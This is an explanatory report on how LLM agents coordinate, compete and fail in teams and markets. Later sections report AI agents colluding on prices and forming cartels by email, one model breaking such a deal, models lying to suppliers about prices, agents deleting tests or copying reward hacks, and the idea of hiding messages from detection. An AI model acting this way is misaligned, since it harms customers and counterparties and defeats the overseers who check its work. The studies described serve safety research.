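The same study compared ways of organising a team. *Independent workers* do the job separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. *Equal peers* discuss the job in rounds. A *central coordinator* divides the work, reads the results and combines them. A *hybrid team* has a coordinator, but the workers can also talk to each other.

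| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Extra work caused by errors (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Equal peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column gives an estimate, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work their coordination failures cause. The figure of 17 for independent workers does not mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes. They failed 63.0% of tasks and a single agent failed 53.4%, so they failed 1.18 times as often. A team with a coordinator failed about as often as a single agent.

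Independent workers did badly partly because nobody compared their answers. If a test can identify the correct answer, as it often can in programming, running several workers and keeping the best result should work much better than this version did.

The number of turns is a reasonable guide to how much computation agents use. Teams with a coordinator and teams of peers both took almost four times as many turns as a single agent, which leaves less reasoning per turn under a fixed budget. By the study's estimate, turns also increase faster than team size, roughly tripling when a team grows from three agents to six.

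The number of turns is a less reliable measure of speed, because agents can work at the same time. Three independent workers would take about four turns each, so they might well finish before a single agent that needs seven. But peers have to wait for each round of discussion, and a coordinator can become a bottleneck. *Claim Plane* (2026) cites a system, Co-Coder, that improved accuracy, cost and finishing time when the parts of a program depended little on each other.

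A coordinator is the safest default when a job has separate parts that must be combined. Peers did slightly better at searching the web, where it helps to try different directions. But in one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. The hybrid was the most expensive structure, and the extra expense brought no benefit. For a short sequence of steps, one agent is usually best.

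### Have better models solved the problem?

Most of these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and some are out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8 on a later version of the terminal tasks when it works alone and 91.9 when it runs a team of subagents, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The team made over a quarter fewer errors, even though the model alone already scored far above the supposed 45% ceiling. But the team may have used more computing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that beating a single query doesn't establish that a team has collective intelligence, and calls for comparisons with equal budgets.

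Agents that share a goal still have trouble working in parallel on the same code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested several setups, including some with Claude Opus 4.8. When the agents didn't know about each other and their changes contradicted, only 16% to 28% of attempts succeeded. Telling the agents that they had a colleague made no significant difference. Letting them talk closed part of the gap but cost more. A single handoff closed most or all of it, but taking turns loses some of the time that parallel work was supposed to save.

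Planning may be a better compromise. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared three methods in nine scripted scenarios. Deciding beforehand who would edit what succeeded in all nine, warning agents about conflicts succeeded in four, and doing nothing succeeded in one. The warnings usually came too late. In a live test with Opus 4.8, planning succeeded every time and the other two methods never did. Nine scenarios are too few for a reliable success rate, but the early plans in CooperBench also helped.

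Coordinators still have an advantage. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), four agents tried to get their users' bug fixes into a program before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all four. The users' interests differed somewhat, so this isn't a pure test of a shared goal. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 92% of the best possible value and a team of peers achieved 81%. The peers rarely put the most valuable fixes first. Once they knew the release manager's order of priority, they did about as well as a team with a leader, which reached 97%. So the peers mainly lacked a common ranking, which a sentence of instructions could supply.

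When Paliskara and colleagues gave agents a shared computing budget, the share of GPT-5.6 agents that ever did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the cost per agent on app-building tasks was lowest with about eight agents. But the total cost rose with every added agent, so a team of eight isn't necessarily the cheapest for a finished app.

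### How much can a message format repair?

A standard format helps most with messages that software can't read, because software can reject them and ask again. *MASLab* (2025) found that when one system ran on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, replies in the wrong format caused between 22% and 57% of its errors, depending on the test. Stronger models probably make far fewer of these errors, so a standard format would help them less.

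Another common failure is that a lead agent submits its work before the other agents have replied. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw this more often in larger teams. A2A's task states could prevent it, because the lead agent can wait while a task is marked "working". However, the task is marked "working" whether the other agent is busy or stuck.

A standard can also settle conventions. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), one agent can either reveal what it knows or use a signal whose meaning the two haven't agreed on. Agents often chose a signal and explained why its meaning was the only "natural" one, while their partners assumed something else. Renaming the actions as red and blue lights changed what some models did. A rule that fixed the meaning of each light would solve this problem, but a protocol's designers can't foresee every convention a job will need.

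Beyond this, the format seems to matter little. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced A2A connections with direct message relay, the outcomes didn't systematically change. Cemri and colleagues note that misalignment arises even among agents in a single system that talk in plain language and can easily read each other's messages. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) describes an equivalent problem in code, where two changes each pass their own tests and merge cleanly but fail together because one agent was working from outdated information.

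Many of the remaining failures happen after agents have the information they need. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that many come after a model has named the problem. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave each urgent patient an agent and spread some patients' details over several calls. When Opus 5 agents failed to book a patient whose details were spread out this way in time, some agent had every relevant fact in 80% of cases, and the agent handling the booking had them all in 57%.

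Khatua and colleagues suspect that models ignore their partners because training has taught them to distrust claims they can't verify. But the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied accepted other agents' claims without checking them. Perhaps agents don't consistently trust or distrust claims, but fail to work out what a claim means for their own next step. Messages that a partner can check, such as the exact definition of a new function, would help under either explanation. A standard could require such messages for code, but the equivalent for a legal opinion is less clear.

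Simple instructions can fix some of these failures. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks that each could solve alone, and found that a simple change to the prompt could fix failures to ask questions and to combine answers. In the clinic, telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, which didn't have those instructions, had reached 84.3%. A company can give such instructions to all its own agents and send them to another company's agent in an A2A message, but the protocol can't make the other company's agent follow them.

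## Do agents with different interests cooperate, fight or collude?

They do all three, depending mainly on what each agent's principal stands to gain and on whether the agents will meet again.

Loyalty to a principal doesn't prevent a bad result. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Suppose two users' assistants, A and B, can each hold one table or many. In each cell below, the first number is what the evening is worth to A's user and the second is what it is worth to B's user:

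| | B holds one table | B holds many |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds one table** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A holds many** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds one table, A's user gets 3 if A holds many and 2 if A holds one. If B holds many, A's user gets 1 if A holds many and 0 if A holds one. Holding many is better for A's user either way, and likewise for B's. So two loyal assistants, however smart, both hold many tables, and each user gets 1 when both could have had 2 if each assistant had held one.

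This is a *social dilemma*, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The two-player version with these payoffs is the prisoner's dilemma. Here, *cooperating* means holding one table and *defecting* means holding many.

### How language models play

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models on a game with these payoffs and on three other social dilemmas, telling each model to maximise its own points. When the agents met only once, the five newer models defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The models were following instructions, so the results don't show that they are selfish by nature, but they do show how loyal agents act when nothing binds them to each other.

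The researchers then changed the rules in several ways. In their results, 0% means the agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows results from a simulated society in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average result | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
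| None | The agents meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same agents will probably meet again | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | Agents change partners but see each partner's record | 23% to 32% | Not measured |
| Mediation | A third party acts for every agent that delegates to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models behave. Reputation did worst. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, although a rating system is meant to reward cooperation. Adding ratings to Agent Cards might therefore do less to encourage cooperation than ratings do among people.

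The results in the last column are more encouraging. Cooperation can survive competition between models if the rules reward cooperation, though without such rules competition eliminated the little cooperation there was.

A longer memory may not help agents cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had seven open models play four dilemmas repeatedly, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds, and found that seeing more rounds weakened their intention to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found no such effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they varied the memory only between two and four rounds. The difference may arise because a long record contains more old defections to react to.

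### Sharing a resource

When many agents share a resource, they can damage it permanently. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, gave groups of agents a lake to fish, a pasture to graze or industrial pollution to limit. According to Hammond and colleagues, the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. When one agent takes too much in dilemmas like these, others often take more too.

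Retaliation can protect cooperation between two traders, but it is a poor way to protect a shared resource such as a lake. In the resource game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the stock never runs down if every agent shows restraint. But if every agent takes the maximum in a single round, even a full stock is permanently destroyed, so the agents get no chance to learn from the mistake.

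The models in GovSim are now old. In a more recent experiment, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability *p*. A fair share is 20 units each, or 2 per round. Most models contributed about that much at every level of risk, including no risk at all, when contributing only reduced their own savings.

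Each player keeps 20 units if the group pays its full share, and an average of 40 × (1 − *p*) if the group pays nothing, which is more than 20 whenever *p* is below one half. So these agents wasted their principals' money when the risk was low. An agent that pays out of habit is also easy to exploit, because others can pay less and rely on it to cover the rest.

### When can two sellers keep prices high?

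Repeated interaction helps agents cooperate, but in a market it can also help sellers keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 in that round, but the other then cuts its own price and both earn 4 in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a seller puts on the next round compared with this one. It is below 1 because money now is worth more than money later and there may not be a next round.

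Keeping the price high is worth

10 + 10*w* + 10*w*² + … = 10 / (1 − *w*).

Undercutting is worth

18 + 4*w* + 4*w*² + … = 18 + 4*w* / (1 − *w*).

The first is at least as large as the second when 10 ≥ 18(1 − *w*) + 4*w*, which gives

*w* ≥ (18 − 10) / (18 − 4) ≈ 0.57.

The numerator is what a seller gains by undercutting once. The same formula applies to the restaurant assistants, which can sustain cooperation if *w* is at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents an 80% chance of another round, well above this threshold.

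Software that reprices every hour meets the condition easily. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of still being on the market in a year. If two shops set prices once a year, *w* is at most 0.5, and each should undercut. If they reprice every hour, the chance that the product survives until the next round is about 0.9999. A seller that undercuts also gets only an hour of extra sales before its rival responds.

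The formula shows when high prices can last, but sellers may never reach them. Always competing hard is also stable, since neither seller gains by raising its price alone. For high prices to last, each seller must be able to see what the other charges, and both must be patient. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other, because the impatient one has more to gain by undercutting.

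### Do pricing programs do this?

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that fairly simple software can find such a strategy by itself. The software used Q-learning, in which a program tries out actions, keeps updating its estimate of how well each one works in each situation, and learns to favour the best. The programs couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They sustained this with milder punishments than the one in the example above. After a price cut, they kept prices low for a limited period and then gradually raised them again. Pricing algorithms simpler than these can also raise prices, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

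The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) adds that margins rose only when both stations had adopted the software. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

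Language models reach high prices much faster than Q-learning does. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano's. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of colluding, but prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were higher, and profits were close to a monopolist's, when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability rather than a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. A manager could write either version without intending to fix prices.

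Fear of price wars was part of the reason. The researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, a real but small effect. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, so the problem didn't disappear as models became more capable.

Lee then tested markets with four sellers, which should make collusion harder, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with as little reasoning as possible. On Lee's scale, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 79%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek's model 24%. GPT-5 nano got none of the extra profit, but customers didn't benefit, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

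In this market, a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three hold theirs raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Under full competition, its profit would be 0.08. By the formula above, collusion can last despite the gain from cutting the price if *w* is at least (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, which is a low threshold even with four sellers.

When Lee mixed the models, Gemini pushed prices up by opening with the highest price, but Claude and DeepSeek priced a few cents below it and took more of the profit. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A regulator looking for the first seller to raise its price would find Gemini, which profited least of the three.

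### Cartels by email

Sellers that can talk to each other may collude explicitly instead of tacitly. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, an informal experiment with three buyers and three sellers, every model tested used an optional message channel to agree on minimum prices.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the company Andon Labs, each agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year in the same location as its rivals. In a July 2026 test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agents could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, as quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. The cut lowered its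 margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and could attract its rivals' customers.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. The new models competed in only four games, but the change between the two Claude versions is large.

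However, all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for sodas and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. So a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct and still engage in another, at least where nobody checks its claims.

It is also easier to refuse a cartel than to avoid tacit collusion. A model can recognise an email proposing a minimum price as price fixing. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment never received such a proposal, and each could describe its own pricing as ordinary caution. Instructions not to collude may not help much. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied markets in which sellers choose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, outside enforcement reduced collusion in those markets, but a ban in the prompt did not. Hammond and colleagues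 warn that agents could hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, which would make collusion harder to detect.

### Are these markets too simple?

Much of the early criticism was about Q-learning. It needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit it, so a real company might never use it. Some researchers also argued that the apparent collusion was only a failure to explore, meaning that the programs had stopped trying lower prices too soon.

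A recent comparison partly supports the critics, finding that not every learning algorithm drifts into collusion. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Of the 28 pairings, 25 reached competitive prices after ten million rounds. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept prices near the ceiling when paired with a copy of itself.

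Some of these objections don't apply to language models. Fish and colleagues point out that the models need no special training to set prices. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted pricing tools built on generative AI. Fish and colleagues also got similar results when they added random noise, gave the sellers unequal demand, or paired different kinds of pricing agent. In Lee's experiment, markets with mixed models were on average no less collusive than markets with one model, and only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive.

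But small choices about how a company uses a model can reverse the result. In Bichler and colleagues' market, language models could keep prices high when they set one price every round after reading both sellers' full price history. They moved toward competitive prices when they instead received a summary of their own past profits and only occasionally updated their probabilities of charging different prices. So an inspector who read the prompt and knew which model was running could still misjudge what it would do.

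The experiments are good evidence that language models can keep prices high without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. No new seller could enter the language-model markets that Lee and Fish studied, for instance, and no manager overruled a price. The petrol study involved real customers, but its software was older and simpler. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that real markets are too messy for collusion.

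### Promises and threats

An agent makes a *commitment* when it binds itself to an action so that backing out is impossible or would leave it worse off. Commitments can solve the restaurant problem. For example, the two assistants could sign an enforceable contract under which an assistant that holds many tables pays 2 to the other.

- If B holds one table, A gets 2 by doing the same. Holding many now brings 3 − 2 = 1.
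- If B holds many, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 by holding one. If A also holds many, the two payments cancel out and it gets 1.

Holding one table is now better whatever B does, so neither assistant has to trust the other. Contracts of this kind produced the best average result in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, but results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56% of the cooperative payoff, while Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning, averaged 114%. An agent can exceed 100% because contracts move points from one agent to another. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A contract also requires somebody who can see what each agent did and enforce the terms, and A2A doesn't provide for either.

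An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose two agents can gain $100 by trading, and one of them publishes code that rejects any share below $80. The other can accept $20 or get nothing, so it should accept. But if both agents publish such code, there is no deal and the $100 is lost. The first agent to commit has an advantage, so each has a reason to hurry. Hammond and colleagues warn of a "commitment race" in which agents bind themselves before they know what the others have done.

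An honest promise can make extortion worse in a similar way. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, becomes more profitable if the criminal can prove that payment will unlock them.

A threat is more convincing when no person can call it off, so principals have a reason to take people out of the decision. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which would have guaranteed a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They also cite a simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even from neutral starting conditions. Those models are old, but if a newer model made a similar mistake, a binding commitment would leave little time to correct it.

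Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting which commitments agents may make and letting agents renegotiate them when circumstances change. But a promise that an agent can easily renegotiate is less reassuring. For routine trade, a modest penalty for breaking a deal seems safer than a promise that nobody can undo.

### What personal agents tell each other

Agents also need to keep some information private. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) collects examples from people whose personal assistants already talk to each other. One user had an assistant ask a sister's assistant for her Netflix code. Another asked an assistant to plan a surprise with a boyfriend's assistant, which then texted the boyfriend. These examples are social media posts, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common such leaks are.

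Ordinary access rules are poorly suited to deciding what one agent should tell another. Hylak would let a roommate's agent check whether anyone has bought dish soap, but not ask about the most embarrassing thing Hylak has ever bought. Answering either question requires the same list of orders, so a rule that opens or closes the whole list would either allow the second question or block the first. Asking the user every time would produce so many requests that people would switch them off. Hylak therefore expects agents to need something like social skills.

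That may be right for dish soap, but it leaves a lot to the model's judgement. Another agent could trick an agent that can read everything into revealing it all. Hylak also suggests dividing personal information among several agents, which would limit the damage. A therapy agent could have a lot of information about its user but be unable to send an email or message a colleague. Developers can also write narrower tools, such as one that reports only whether the household bought a certain product in the past week. That would settle the soap question without exposing the rest of the list.

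The buyers in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining experiment lost money by revealing their budgets, so a sensible agent keeps its limit private. But a seller that doesn't know what a buyer can pay may ask for too much and lose a sale that would have helped both. Hammond and colleagues point out that smarter agents won't necessarily fix this, because they still have a reason to hide the information.

A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could give their price limits to a program that reports only whether a deal is possible and then erases both numbers. A human go-between can promise to forget the numbers but can't deliberately do so. The buyer would still need proof that the program deletes what it receives, and an agent that runs under opaque execution doesn't have to provide any.

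## How do mistakes and cheating spread among agents?

Mistakes and cheating spread when one agent starts a bad plan and others adopt it, which is called *contagion*. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug and deletes the test that detects it. A second agent might never think of doing that on its own, but if it reads "the test was broken, so I removed it" in the team's notes, it may delete the test from its own copy of the code. A safety evaluation that runs each agent alone can measure how often agents start bad plans, but not how often they would adopt another agent's.

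### When does a bad plan keep spreading?

Suppose agents go wrong unprompted in one task out of 10,000. If the tasks are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 goes wrong is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day should therefore expect a case on most days, even though each agent looks very safe.

Now suppose each affected agent reaches 8 others and 20% of them adopt the plan. Each case then causes 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 more on average, and the tenth generation has about 110 new cases. If each affected agent reaches only 4 others, it causes 0.8 more, and the spread dies out. The expected total, including the first case, is

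1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

The spread can keep growing only if each case causes more than one other on average. Even then, it may stop by chance. If each agent has 8 contacts and a 20% chance of persuading each one, the first agent has a 17% chance of persuading none of them (0.8⁸), and about 30% of outbreaks eventually die out.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, uses an epidemic model of this kind. In the model, the number of contacts depends on how often an affected agent passes on its work and how long it stays affected. An agent that contacts two others an hour for four hours reaches eight. If someone stops it after two hours, it reaches four, and in this example that reduction is enough to end the spread.

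Making agents ten times less likely to start a bad plan would cut the daily chance of a first case from 63% to about 10%. But it wouldn't change how a bad plan spreads after a first case. A developer who wants to prevent outbreaks has to work on reducing both the chance of a first case and the spread that follows.

The arithmetic assumes that every contact is new and independent. In a real team, agents soon run out of colleagues to persuade, and one agent may hear the same plan from several others. The model is therefore better for comparing remedies than for forecasting how many agents will go wrong.

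### Will an agent continue someone else's bad plan?

Wu and colleagues measured adoption of bad plans in 20 simulated office and technical tasks, in areas such as refunds, medical privacy and software releases. To produce the beginning of each plan, they gave a harmful request to a model modified to weaken its safeguards. The model looked up the relevant facts and prepared a prohibited action, but the researchers stopped it before the action ran. They then presented this history to another model as its own earlier work, with the single instruction "Continue".

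Each model also received the normal version of the task and, separately, the harmful request by itself. A protected log recorded whether the model carried out the prohibited action, so harmful talk alone didn't count.

| Model | Normal task | Harmful request | Inherited plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
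| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm rose from 0–5% on normal tasks to 40–95% with an inherited plan. This comparison exaggerates the plan's effect, because the inherited history also contained a harmful request. The last two columns give a fairer comparison. The increase for DeepSeek, from 40% to 85%, is convincing because nine scenarios changed from safe to harmful and none changed the other way. For Qwen, which obeyed nearly every harmful request anyway, the difference could easily be chance.

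The prepared action seems to have mattered most. When the researchers cut the history off partway, DeepSeek did no harm, but it didn't complete any of those tasks safely either. It ran out of time or left them unresolved, so the lack of harm doesn't show that it had recognised the danger.

The researchers didn't observe bad plans arising and spreading on their own. They supplied every bad plan, and no recipient had the chance to pass one on. Twenty normal tasks per model are also far too few to measure how often agents come up with bad plans themselves. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

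Contagion also requires a path between agents, and Wu and colleagues found that one can exist by accident. A popular tool for testing coding agents runs each agent in a separate container, which is meant to isolate its work. With the tool's default settings, the researchers left a message in one container and could read it from another. Turning off the receiving container's network access closed the path.

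Real incidents are harder to interpret. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board may have both brought together agents that were already misbehaving and persuaded others to join them.

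### Copied cheating

An experimenter can separate these explanations by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed before they ran. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. *Reward hacking* is earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

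Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected".

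These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test, even if cheating no longer looks permitted.

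After seeing an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. Fresh agents that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, so starting a new conversation removed most of the difference.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

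The networks are weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with records. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it can't have caused most of the first wave. Some agents probably began cheating because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a follow-up, cheating rose from 0% to 14% when six honest teammates had failed the test. The problem also mattered, since no agent cheated in 3,055 attempts at a second problem. Part of the gap between 44% and 2% may therefore come from the problems rather than the neighbours.

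Every problem in these experiments had a faulty test that honest agents could never pass. Agents that can succeed honestly have less reason to copy a cheat. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a study from Meta, that a weak model can lead a much stronger one to cheat, even on problems that have honest solutions. They trained small open models on coding tests with a loophole until the models learned to exploit it, then showed those models' code to 14 other models. Given five examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 74% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, Claude Opus 5 16% and GPT-5.5 0.2%.

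GPT-5.5's cheating rate was low only on its first attempts. When those failed and it saw the error messages, it cheated in 15% of cases with three examples and 25% with ten. A safety test that stops after the first answer would miss this cheating.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when copied cheating grows along a chain of agents. Each agent sees *k* pieces of code that passed the tests. Let *θ* be its chance of cheating if exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* its chance of passing honestly if none is. When cheats are rare, their share of passing code is multiplied at each step by

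*R* = *kθ* / *u*.

Suppose *k* is 5 and *θ* is 10%. On easy problems, where agents pass honestly 80% of the time, *R* is about 0.6 and honest code crowds out the cheats. On hard problems, where they pass honestly 30% of the time, *R* is about 1.7 and cheating spreads, even though the agents are no more willing to copy. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating did grow along chains of hard problems, and the comments justifying the cheats became more persuasive. Agents that seem safe on routine work may therefore spread cheats when most of the team is stuck.

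### One false claim in a team

Honest mistakes can spread in a similar way. If one agent uses an outdated figure, the figure looks more reliable each time another agent repeats it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled this process. Let *s* be the chance that an agent currently relies on a false claim. In each round, an agent that relies on it drops it with probability *δ*, and an agent that doesn't may pick it up from each affected colleague with probability *β*. If every agent reads *k* others, their model simplifies to

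next *s* = (1 − *δ*)*s* + (1 − *s*)[1 − (1 − *βs*)^*k*].

The first part covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that pick it up from at least one colleague. A rare claim spreads if *βk* is greater than *δ*. For example, if agents read four colleagues each round, adopt a claim 20% of the time and drop it 50% of the time, then *βk* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.5, so the claim spreads. An affected agent keeps the claim for two rounds on average and has eight chances to pass it on, so it affects 1.6 more agents, as before.

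For less regular networks, the model replaces *k* with the *spectral radius*, a measure of how strongly the connections reinforce one another. In a chain where messages travel only one way, the spectral radius is 0, so this rule predicts no lasting growth, but the first agent's mistake can still reach the last agent, which writes the final report. Xie and colleagues treat the rule as a rough guide rather than a calibrated forecast.

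The researchers tested six popular frameworks for building agent teams by giving the first agent an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on the notice, including in teams with a reviewer. When the researchers fitted their model to the results, *δ* was at most 0.025, which means agents hardly ever dropped the claim.

The test was difficult for the agents because the notice was in the first agent's system instructions, which models learn to trust. The test shows how far a mistake can spread once an agent accepts it, but not how often agents make such mistakes themselves.

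How far a mistake spread also depended on which agent made it first. In LangGraph, a coordinator's mistake reached every agent, while a worker's reached 9.7% of agents on average. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A coordinator can, however, correct its workers' mistakes.

### Following the crowd

Agents can influence each other without exchanging arguments. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs from separate online markets. Some markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In those markets, songs with a lucky start became hits, and the hits differed between markets.

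Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent saw 48 song titles, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the agents in one market of 1,440 could not see earlier recommendations. The agents in 16 other markets of 720 each could see how many recommendations each song had received, and half of these markets also listed the most popular songs first.

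The researchers compared each song's share of recommendations, *p*, with its share when agents chose independently, *q*. Their main measure adds up, over all the songs,

*p* × ln(*p* / *q*).

The total is 0 if the shares are identical and increases as they diverge. If two songs would each get half of the recommendations independently but instead get 80% and 20%, the total is about 0.19.

By this measure, the models followed the crowd more than people did. Their average divergence was about nine times the human level when they saw only the counts, and about four times when the list was also sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

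People also corrected their mistakes more reliably. In 15 of the 16 human markets, later choices were closer to people's independent tastes than earlier ones. Language models' choices didn't consistently improve. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, but even the models that were less susceptible didn't reliably correct themselves.

The comparison with people is only approximate, because people listened to songs and chose how many to try, while agents read lyrics and always tried four. The experiment also had no objectively wrong recommendations. Still, it gives a reason to be careful with registries that show how many clients have hired each agent, because an early lead could reflect luck rather than quality.

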